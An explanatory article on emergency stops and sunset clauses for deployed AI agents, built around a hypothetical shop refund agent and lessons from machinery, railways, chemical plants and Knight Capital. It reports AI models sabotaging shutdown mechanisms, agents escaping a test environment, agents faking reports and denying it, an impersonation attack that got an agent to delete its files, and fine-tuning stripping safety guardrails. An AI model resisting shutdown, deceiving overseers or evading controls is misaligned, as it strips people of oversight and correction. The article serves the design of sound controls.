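# Emergency stops and sunset clauses for deployed AI systems

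## What are an emergency stop and a sunset clause?

An emergency stop, often called a kill switch, is a means of halting all or part of a running AI system at short notice. A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, permission or contract on a set date unless someone renews it. Both deal with systems already in use, where testing before release has missed something or circumstances have changed since. If nobody acts, a system with an emergency stop keeps running, while one under a sunset clause must stop when its permission expires.

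### The parts of a deployed system

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle complaints. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks through tools such as browsers, code and accounts. The shop's agent can look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, mentions customer service as a job agents already do and payments as one of the changes they can make to the outside world.

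A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. An ordinary program on the shop's server gathers the message, the order record and the refund policy, and sends them to a model service, the online interface through which a company lets others use its model. The model consists of weights, the numbers that training produced, and runs on specialised hardware in a data centre. The service returns text, in this case a request to refund £40 on the order. The program checks the request against any limits the shop has set and calls the payment tool with a credential, a digital key that lets a program use an account. The payment company sends the £40 only after this call.

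In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) strongly emphasizes the gap between a model's request for a payment and the payment itself. A model's output becomes an action only when conventional software carries it out. Someone can revoke that software's credential, close its account or cut its connection, regardless of what the model outputs.

Engineers call this program the harness, but they disagree on what it includes. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the term for the instructions and guardrails around the model and counts tools separately, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the tools. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, keeps its state and has effects outside itself. Listing the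 tools separately is more useful for planning a stop, because an operator can remove one tool and leave everything else running.

Different organisations control these parts. The developer builds the model, holds the weights and usually runs the model service. The deployer, here the shop, runs the program, writes its instructions, chooses the tools and holds the credentials. The infrastructure operator, a cloud or data-centre company, owns the machines. This division varies from case to case. Some developers own their data centres, and the payment tool typically belongs to yet another company. If the shop downloads openly published weights and runs them itself, the developer cannot switch the model off.

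Perez concludes that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it. For example, when the shop revokes the refund agent's payment credential, the refunds stop, but the agent may keep writing to customers and promising them money.

### From slowing the service to deleting the model

An emergency stop does not have to shut down the whole system. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the measures a developer can take after release into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often they can call the model, restrictions on capabilities, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. Stephen Bigelow, in the trade publication TechTarget, describes a similar progression for businesses that run agents. It starts with slowing the agent or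 pausing a single session, moves to circuit breakers that trip automatically when spending or request rates pass a limit, and ends with a hard stop that cuts the agent's connections and revokes its keys. For the refund agent, the combined range is roughly as follows.

| Measure | Effect on the refund agent | Who can usually apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the service | It handles 50 complaints an hour instead of 2,000 | Developer or deployer |
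| Blocking users | One customer, or the whole shop, loses access | Deployer for the customer, developer for the shop |
| Disabling one capability | It answers questions but cannot pay refunds | Deployer, by withdrawing the payment tool; developer, by barring tool use |
| Rollback | An earlier version of the model or program takes over | Developer for the model, deployer for the program |
| Suspension | It pauses, and everything stays in place for a restart | Deployer, or developer for the model service |
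| Shutdown | The program ends, the model leaves the market or the machines lose power | Each of the three, for its own part |
| Deletion | The weights, or the agent's program and data, no longer exist | Whoever holds the copies |

These measures don't have to be used in order, and O'Brien and colleagues allow them to be combined. One of their combinations cuts off everybody except users on a list approved beforehand, such as emergency services. Rollback changes what the agent does next but does not bring back money already paid, and it helps only if the older version lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing several versions at once.

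Partial measures are less likely than a shutdown to break the products that other companies have built on a model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries, such failures could cause loss of life. A manager who can withdraw the payment tool alone will probably hesitate less than one whose only option is to close the complaints desk. But a partial measure works only if somebody knows which part is at fault. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company's filters are failing against a new kind of attack. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but removes the model for everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue the attack.

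Any emergency stop has to sit where the agent cannot interfere with it. Bigelow places it in a separate layer of control, outside the agent's own program, arguing that an agent able to ignore a stop command will ignore it. This claim is stronger than the evidence. Chen and colleagues, whose work Perez cites, built a benchmark from realistic, harmless scenarios and found resistance to shutdown at a rate of about 16 per cent, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour they tested. Bigelow's advice still holds, because a stop that failed one time in six would be no use for an agent that pays out money. A separate layer also helps when the agent's program freezes, since a frozen program cannot carry out its own stop command.

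### What makes a clause a sunset clause

The sunset clause comes from legislation. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) defines it as a provision that sets an expiry date for all or part of a law, with expiry either automatic or dependent on a decision of the legislature. *There Goes the Sun* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026) distinguishes a specific sunset provision, which is a date in a single statute, from a general sunset law, which requires legislators to review and reauthorise agencies or programmes regularly.

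Permission to run an AI system can expire in the same way. The shop's board could approve the refund agent only until 31 March, and a regulator or a supplier's contract could also set an end date. This is a time-limited authorisation, and when it expires the system must stop or be approved again.

Unlike an expired law, software can keep operating after its permission lapses. If the program still holds a working credential on 1 April, it will go on paying refunds without authority until someone switches it off. A sunset clause for software therefore needs a technical counterpart, such as a credential that expires on the same day as the permission.

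A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause because it requires someone to examine whether a rule or system still works but doesn't end it on a set date. Section 14A of the United Kingdom's *Interpretation Act 1978* lets those who make secondary legislation include a duty to review it, a date on which it ceases to have effect, or both. If the shop's board promises a review by 31 March and forgets, the agent keeps working on 1 April.

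In practice the two are usually used together. Molloy and colleagues describe the pair as an early warning system, and argue that a sunset clause protects people only if it is well drafted and a substantive review precedes renewal. They also distinguish between monitoring clauses, which require data to be collected steadily, and evaluation clauses, which require the whole law to be judged against its aims. For the refund agent, monitoring would mean keeping a running record of refunds and errors. Without it, the board would have little to review at the sunset date.

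A developer sets a retirement date once it has decided to withdraw a system. For example, it announces that it will withdraw the model behind the shop's agent on 31 March, and its customers plan their move. A sunset clause leaves the decision open until the date, and a good record can be a reason to continue. Retirement may also apply to only one part of a system. *Decommission*, by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, uses "decommissioning" for the entire production system and distinguishes it from retiring a model or a dataset. The shop can replace a retired model and keep its agent.

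A temporary suspension begins with a halt, and people expect the system to come back. Perez recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a United States government directive, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. No permission had expired, and the question was when the models could return.

### Two defaults, applied to the refund agent

Molloy and colleagues point out that a law ordinarily stays in force until another law repeals it, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires unless it is renewed. Like an ordinary law, software in use continues by default, so the refund agent keeps answering complaints until someone stops it.

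Whether an agent keeps running or stops by default determines who has to act. With an emergency stop, the agent runs until someone notices the trouble, has the authority to intervene and does so. People may not use a stop even when a rule requires it. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots on an unstable landing approach made the required go-around only about 3 per cent of the time. With a sunset clause, the agent stops unless someone who wants it to continue acts before the deadline, so a person who wants it stopped does not have to discover or prove anything.

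An emergency stop is meant for sudden harm. If a faulty update on a Saturday night leads the agent to approve every complaint it receives, at 200 refunds a minute and £40 each, the shop loses £8,000 a minute. If an employee takes fifteen minutes to see the alert and find the right dashboard, the shop has lost £120,000. A sunset clause that ends the agent's permission on 31 March doesn't help here. Even an emergency stop only limits the loss, and in the fastest cases it may do little. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and undoing the trades is slow, expensive and incomplete. An automatic limit on refunds per minute would protect the shop better than a button that a human has to press.

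Slow drift is harder to stop because nobody can point to the moment when it became serious. A shop's refund rate can rise as customers learn which complaints succeed and tell each other, staff add exceptions to the agent's instructions, and the developer updates the model. If the shop refunds 4 per cent of orders in January and the share grows by a quarter of a percentage point each month, it will reach 7 per cent a year later without an alarming change in any month. Perez illustrates the general problem with an assistant that strays from its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies a halt.

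Monitoring can catch some of this. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected about 95 per cent of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. That monitor followed an agent's steps towards a violation, so the result may not apply to a trend spread across thousands of separate complaints. A sunset clause gives the board a chance to spot the trend if it compares the current agent with the one it first approved. If the board compares the agent only with last month's version, or renews without reading anything, it will renew the agent without noticing the drift.

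An emergency stop is least effective when an agent has been neglected. For example, the team that set up the agent may have moved to other work and the refund policy may have changed, while the agent's credential still gives it access to the payment account. Even if the stop button works, nobody is watching for a reason to press it. The button may also have stopped working without anyone knowing, which is why Bigelow recommends regular shutdown drills while an agent is in use. Under a sunset clause, the neglected agent's permission expires because nobody applies to renew it. If the credential expires too, the payments stop even if everyone has forgotten about the agent.

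The same mechanism will also shut down an agent that works well and that customers rely on, if the person responsible for renewal is on leave in March. Complaints will build up from 1 April until the shop restores the permission or brings in a fallback, such as an older model, another supplier or a manual process. A shop that has let go of the staff who issued refunds by hand may have no fallback. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to define fallbacks for their customers before any interruption. A planned expiry requires the same preparation as an emergency.

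## What do factories, railways and financial markets show about stopping safely?

Factories, railways and trading firms stopped automated systems long before AI agents existed, and found that a stop can itself cause accidents. Perez sorts stops into four types by what makes them difficult.

| Type | Perez's example | Who may stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | Somebody has to press the button |
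| Sequenced | Chemical plant | Trained operators, regulators and courts | An abrupt halt can cause the accident |
| Networked | Railway | Passengers, drivers and controllers, each in part | One halted train affects the others |
| Distributed | AI agent | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Other parts keep running, and the agent may work around the halt |

This scheme has no separate type for financial trading, although trading software is probably the older technology most similar to an AI agent. It acts through accounts on other companies' systems, faster than anyone can follow.

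### The red button on a machine

The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known to engineers as ISO 13850, contains the basic rules for emergency stops on machines. A single human action must set off the stop, which must work at all times and override every other function of the machine. But it must not disable other protection, such as fire suppression or the means of freeing a trapped person. After someone presses the button, the machine stays stopped until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must allow a restart but not start the machine itself.

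ISO also requires emergency stops to be designed so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. The designer works out in advance how fast the machine should slow down, which parts must keep running and in what order the rest should halt, so a worker who sees a sleeve caught in a roller can simply press the button.

An emergency stop button must normally stop the whole machine. ISO allows a button to cover only one section if stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but people nearby must be able to tell what each button stops. Some machines don't need an emergency stop. The European Commission's guide to EU machinery law gives the example of machines that might become unstable or break apart if they stopped faster than usual. The guide also treats emergency stops as a back-up to guards and other protective devices,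 not a replacement for them.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2016), better known as IEC 60204-1, is a standard for machines' electrical equipment. It distinguishes three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes for the company's robot arms. In a category 0 stop, the control system cuts the arm's power immediately. In category 1, the arm slows down under control and loses power only once it is still. In category 2, the arm also comes to a controlled halt, but its motors keep their power and it can resume quickly.

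Cutting the power at once is not always the safest way to stop a machine. Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, points out that a vertical axis without a brake can drop even after its compressed air supply has safely shut down. A category 2 stop leaves the machine powered, so a fault in the control system could set it moving again. The European Commission therefore requires the control system to monitor such a stop for as long as it lasts. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 in an emergency and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

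The online shop faces the same choice with its refund agent. If it revokes the payment credential halfway through a refund, as in category 0, the money may already have been sent while the order record still shows the refund as unpaid. A restarted agent could then pay it again. In a stop modelled on category 1, the shop would refuse new refunds, let the program finish and record the current one, and then revoke the credential. Pausing the program with its credential still valid resembles category 2 and suits routine maintenance. If the agent is approving 200 bad refunds a minute, the shop should cut access at once and correct any double payment later.

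### The button at Davis station

People can fail to use even a simple emergency stop button. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. His clothing caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Braddish's *Escalator accident* describes surveillance video of more than a dozen commuters walking past. According to Perez, more than twenty minutes passed before a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. Two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, so at least some people were willing to help. The stop button was marked, and riders did not need permission to press it.

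The transit authority, the MBTA, then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), a June notice about another station on the network, tells riders to note where the buttons are as they approach. In July the same escalator at Davis caught another rider's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the person ahead pressed the button and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

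The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are not enough to establish that. In July the rescuer was on the same escalator, while in February people were passing on a parallel staircase. Riders may also have learned about the button from news coverage of McCluskey's death.

Publicizing an emergency stop can also invite misuse. Washington's transit authority initially did not advertise its escalators' emergency stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. A routine "glide stop" slows an escalator gently over as much as 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), but an emergency stop is immediate and can injure people. The authority ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London's railway byelaws impose a fine on anyone who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause.

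### Bringing down a chemical plant

A chemical reactor may hold material that is hot, under pressure and still reacting. If a power cut stops the cooling pump while the reaction continues, heat builds up. An abrupt halt can therefore cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut the plant down in a fixed order. For example, they might stop adding ingredients, keep the cooling running until the reaction dies away, and only then switch off the pumps.

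Industrial plants have several layers of protection in case one fails. Perez lists the operator's response to an alarm, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment. Engineers call the automatic shutdown layer a safety instrumented system. A sensor measures something such as pressure, and a logic unit operates shutdown valves if the reading crosses a threshold. The valves bring the plant to a safe state, a condition in which a halted system causes no further harm.

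In a common design, a loss of power or signal also sends the plant towards its safe state. For example, a valve on the feed line might need power to stay open, so a broken wire closes it. The designer chooses in advance how each valve will behave, which makes this different from switching off the whole plant. This design occasionally causes an unnecessary shutdown. Perez notes that it is the usual design because of industry practice, not the technical standard.

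The shutdown layer runs on software, so attackers can target it. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attack came to light because the malware accidentally triggered a shutdown. If it had worked as intended, the attackers could have disabled the plant's protection without anyone noticing until the plant passed a dangerous limit and failed to shut down.

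The human layer can fail as well. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room but did not show the cause, and the staff put them down to a familiar problem with liquid in the pipes. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

### Stopping one train among many

On a railway, a halted train can endanger the train behind it. Signals normally admit only one train at a time to each stretch of track, but early railways also had to protect trains that stalled where fixed signals could not warn the next driver. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway's rule book required the rear guard of a stalled train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and to clip detonators, which are small explosive charges, to the rail along the way. A driver who ran over one had to stop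 and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. A failure in communication therefore held trains back, much as a broken wire closes the plant's valve.

As trains got faster, they needed more distance to brake, and guards had to walk impractically far back along the track to warn the next train. Crews can now clip a wire across both rails, so the signalling system registers that stretch as occupied and turns the signals behind the train to danger. Drivers and guards can also warn the signaller by radio or telephone.

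Passengers have less direct control. Perez explains that on current carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This makes sense if a carriage fills with smoke in a tunnel, but passengers may not know how the alarm works. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm because of smoke, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that staff had received it. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers similarly left a train by themselves.

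A stopped train may also be unsafe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with new rules on securing parked trains. A robotaxi that stalls in a live traffic lane has likewise stopped without reaching a safe state.

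### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its share orders to the market. In about 45 minutes it built up positions that eventually cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how this happened.

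Knight had updated its order router for a new trading programme, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped the old code from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete, and had not tested the code again. The update reused the switch that had once activated the old code. When the new orders arrived, the eighth server ran the old code, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 397 million shares.

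Starting at about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed such emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm and lagged when trading was heavy.

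Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, so technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the faulty old code on those servers too and increased the losses. The SEC concluded that technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

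Knight Capital's losses from a trading error pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC fined the company for breaking the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the agency had already adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also catch duplicate orders and orders with an erroneous price or size. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

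The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 explicitly requires a kill function: an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. A kill function would have stopped Knight from adding to its losses, but it could not have reversed the trades already made.

A limit that acts before an order leaves the firm can prevent most of the damage. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The company ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. Together, these positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes, so a working limit could have tripped within about a second.

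### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Much of this experience applies to the refund agent. An automatic limit on its refunds does what Knight's unconnected limit should have done. The steps for stopping the agent also need to happen in the right order. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them.

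The shop could also copy the chemical plant's valve. Its payment credential could expire every five minutes unless a separate monitoring program renewed it. If the monitor crashed or lost its connection, the refunds would stop. The shop would have some needless interruptions, as chemical plants do, and would need people to handle complaints during them.

The comparison with the red button is weaker. Under ISO's normal rule, one action stops the whole machine, but nobody involved in running an AI agent controls all of its parts. People near the danger may also be unable to stop the agent. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. A physical switch on the oven would solve that problem, but there may be no obvious place to put one for an agent that moves money between distant computers.

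Anyone can be allowed to press an escalator's stop button because a false alarm usually does little harm. Software that accepts a stop command from anyone is riskier. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. An agent's stop command therefore needs some check on who is giving it, but the check must not delay someone in a real emergency.

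Perez considers strategic resistance the main difference between AI and older machines. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a capable agent can work out how its shutdown mechanism operates and try to defeat it. He cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. But the situations were artificial, and Perez acknowledges that nobody knows how often this happens in real use.

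He also argues that the behaviour now occurs outside the laboratory, citing the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape containment, but weaker evidence that they can defeat a stop, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it.

Triton shows that safety engineers already had to plan for an intelligent opponent. People outside the plant wrote that malware, but with an AI agent, the opponent could be the system the safety layer is supposed to stop. Keeping the stop separate from the agent is still sensible, but the separation must include credentials. If the refund agent can log in to the program that enforces its limits, it may be able to change them.

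The evidence for stopping an AI system may also be less reliable, because an agent might falsify it to keep running, whereas a pressure sensor can only break. In a case study that Perez cites, AI agents doing financial work under threat of dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when questioned. The shop should therefore count refunds from the payment company's records, which its agent cannot edit.

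## Where can an AI system be stopped, and what does each stop leave running?

The refund agent needs a model, a program, credentials, a network connection, electricity and chips, and somebody can cut off each of them. The cutoffs differ in who controls them, how quickly they work and how much else they shut down. The times in the table start when somebody gives the order, and they are rough estimates based on how each part works, not measurements.

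| Stop point | Who can use it | How fast | What halts | What may keep running | What else goes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Anyone whose messages reach the model | Its next reply, if it complies | The current task | Queued steps, other sessions, the agent's program | Almost nothing |
| Model service | Developer, or a cloud company that offers the model | Seconds to minutes | New replies from that model | The program, its credentials, actions already sent | Every product that uses the blocked account or model |
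| Agent program | Deployer | Seconds | The loop that turns replies into actions | Scheduled jobs, other agents it has started, valid credentials | Other work done through the same program |
| Credentials and tools | Deployer, or the company behind the tool | Seconds to minutes | One kind of action, such as refunds | The conversation and all other tools | Other software with the same credential |
| Cloud account and network | Infrastructure operator, or deployer for its own account | Minutes | Everything in the account, or its contact with the outside | Copies elsewhere, jobs already passed to other companies | The shop's website and order records |
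| Data-centre power | Infrastructure operator | Seconds, once every supply is off | Every machine in the building | Copies in other buildings | All other customers in the building |
| Chip licence (proposed) | Whoever issues the licences | Possibly days | Computing on that chip | Chips without the mechanism | Everything else the chip was doing |

### Asking the model to stop

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users can usually tell an agent to stop in the same chat window where they assign it work. A chat command is the most convenient way to stop an agent, and it leaves almost everything else running. But the model has to interpret the command like any other text, and models sometimes misinterpret it.

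*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) measured how agents built on six models handled a user adding, revising or withdrawing a requirement partway through a long task on a website. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new request. Further messages from the user generally helped, but not reliably. These interruptions weren't emergency stops, and a plain "stop" is probably easier to follow than a revised request. But an agent that overlooks a cancelled item could also overlook an instruction to cancel a refund.

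*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that automatically generates safety tests for agents, has a category for agents that continue after a clear signal to stop, pause or wait for review. Its scenarios include medication dispensing, warehouse transport and construction equipment, with a deadline or a nearly finished job that gives the agent a reason to complete the current step. An agent fails if it carries out actions that were already queued when the signal came. By this standard, the refund agent would fail if it replied "I have stopped" and then paid the ten refunds in its queue.

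Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, so an emergency stop can't depend on the agent's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown controls as system-level privileges outside the agent's reasoning loop and prevent the agent from tampering with them.

### When a machine has a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) asks whether a machine could have its own reason to let people switch it off. It models a robot that wants whatever a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. Only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

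If the robot acts at once, it can expect E[U], the average of U over everything it considers possible. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it defers and the human judges correctly, the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. Its average is therefore at least as good as either alternative:

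E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the refund agent estimates that a batch of refunds has an 80 per cent chance of gaining the shop £1,000 in repeat business and a 20 per cent chance of losing it £2,000 to fraud. Paying at once is worth £400 on average (£800 minus £400). Deferring to a manager who always judges correctly is worth £800, because the manager blocks the fraudulent batches and allows the rest.

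Managers make mistakes, though. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the general formula for the incentive to defer:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and the robot has a reason to defer as long as Δ is not negative. If the manager is wrong one time in ten, for good and bad batches alike, deferring is worth £680, which is still more than the £400 from paying at once. Paying at once is better only if the manager is wrong more than a third of the time. But if the agent is 99 per cent sure that the batch is good, deferring stops being worthwhile once the manager is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. An agent therefore has little reason to let its overseers switch it off if it is very confident in its own judgement and expects them to make mistakes.

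The result also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, which may not be true of a trained model. The game also treats the human's attention as unlimited, but no manager could judge each refund at 200 a minute.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked on a different problem, which was how to interrupt a system that learns from rewards without teaching it to avoid interruptions. If the refund agent earns a reward for each complaint it closes, and a manager pauses it whenever it attempts a large refund, the agent might learn to split large refunds into small ones to avoid the pauses.

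*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates an earlier definition of safe interruptibility. An interruption overrides the learner's choice of action with some probability. This probability may rise towards 1 over time, but the learner must not be interrupted constantly, or it could never find out what works. The learner is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would earn the most reward if there were no further interruptions.

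Q-learning, a standard method, meets this definition as long as the learner explores enough. It estimates the value of each action by assuming that the learner will make the best available choice at the next step. An interruption changes what the learner does next but not that assumption, so it doesn't distort the estimate.

This result is useful for training, but it only covers what a system learns from interruptions. It doesn't help with a trained model that infers from its instructions that a halt would leave its task undone.

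### Cutting off the model service

The developer can stop answering the agent's requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use, including several that can stop or restrict a running system. Its evidence comes from four commercial providers (Amazon's AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI), all of which can already limit access by account, revoke it, and cap how many requests a customer can send. Anthropic, for example, allows 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its fourth.

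Lowering an account's request limit can act as a partial stop. If the faulty refund agent needs at least one reply from the model for each refund, cutting the shop's limit to 50 requests a minute would reduce its losses from £8,000 to at most £2,000 a minute. Blocking the account would stop all new decisions.

Neither measure stops the shop's own program, which may still have refunds waiting to go out. Businesses often set up their software to switch to another supplier when a request fails, so that it keeps working during outages. An emergency stop may trigger the same switch, and the program would then carry on with a different model. A shop with this kind of fallback needs to make sure that a deliberate stop also turns off the fallback.

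Some developers also offer the same model through several companies. Customers can reach Anthropic's models through Anthropic itself, AWS Bedrock or Vertex AI, so a complete withdrawal has to cover all three. To cut off only some users, a service must be able to tell them apart. Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026, although the government's directive covered only foreign nationals, because the company could not sort its users by nationality, Perez explains.

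Assuming a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium skill, Ansari found that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms rely on technology that at least one large provider already uses commercially. But Ansari judged none of them adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

### Halting the program and withdrawing its tools

A shop that runs an AI agent on its own server can end the agent's program within seconds, without asking anyone, but scheduled tasks and requests to other companies' agents may continue afterward. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that stopping one agent requires a reliable record of all the tasks it has started or handed to other agents. Without that record, the shop won't know what else to halt.

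The same work suggests giving automated monitors some authority to stop agents, because they can react faster than people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers also provide gentler options, such as letting an operator redirect an agent mid-task without ending the whole workflow. It also makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

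Revoking the payment credential stops only the refunds. The shop can do this, or the payment company can if the shop's staff are asleep. The four providers that Ansari studied also offer ways to restrict which tools a model may call and, in some cases, to require a person's approval for each action.

If an agent shares a credential with other systems, revoking it disrupts them too. For example, revoking a payment key that the shop's checkout also uses will prevent customers from buying anything. Giving the agent its own credential avoids this problem. Revocation also may not take effect immediately, because some online services check a credential only when a session begins and let that session continue until it expires.

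None of these stops covers the whole agent, so Perez proposes a legal duty to keep a working stop at every site where someone can halt an agentic system.

### Cutting off the machines

A cloud company can suspend a customer's account, withdraw its specialised processors or refuse to run a particular model. Cloud companies already suspend accounts routinely. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of twenty hardware-level controls and puts this type of control in the highest category, "currently deployable".

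Suspending the account doesn't require the shop's consent or the agent's cooperation, so it is useful when the shop has lost control of the agent or is itself the problem. But if the shop keeps its website and order database in the same account, suspension shuts them down too, and the shop may be unable to see which refunds the agent has paid. Cutting only the agent's network connection keeps those records available, but the program will keep running and may retry whatever was blocked when the connection returns.

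A customer can also move to another provider, perhaps in a country with looser rules, or buy its own machines. Cloud companies keep detailed records of what each customer uses, but one company's records don't show what the customer runs elsewhere.

Cutting the power is the bluntest option. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdle to controls that a data centre applies to its own machines. But a large data centre may serve thousands of businesses, and cutting its power could disrupt them too. Its batteries and generators are designed to keep it running when the grid fails, so somebody has to shut those off as well. The weights survive on disk, and a copy running in another building is unaffected.

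### Why nobody can recall published weights

Model weights are data, so anyone who has a copy can make another. When a developer publishes them, people download them and run them on their own machines without contacting the developer again. The developer can take down the download page, change the licence terms or delete its own copy, but copies already downloaded will keep working. The same is true of copies stolen from the developer's servers. This gives some protection to a shop that runs its refund agent on downloaded weights, because no developer can suddenly take the model away.

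Developers can't repair these copies either. When a developer fixes a fault in a model that it serves itself, all its customers get the fix, but people running published weights have to choose to install it. Ansari's hardware paper adds that anyone can strip out or forge the data that records where a model came from. A cloud company with orders to stop a certain model may therefore fail to recognise a renamed and slightly altered copy.

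The model's own refusals may disappear as well. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, typically needs less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training. *Beyond Training* cites experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning disabled a model's safety guardrails.

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so a cloud company may be able to stop many of their copies. But developers can now compress capable models to fit on consumer machines, which no cloud company controls.

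Other stop points still work. A payment company can refuse an agent's refund requests whatever weights the agent runs on, and Ansari notes that such controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning. They protect the payment account, but not the next victim of someone using the model for fraud.

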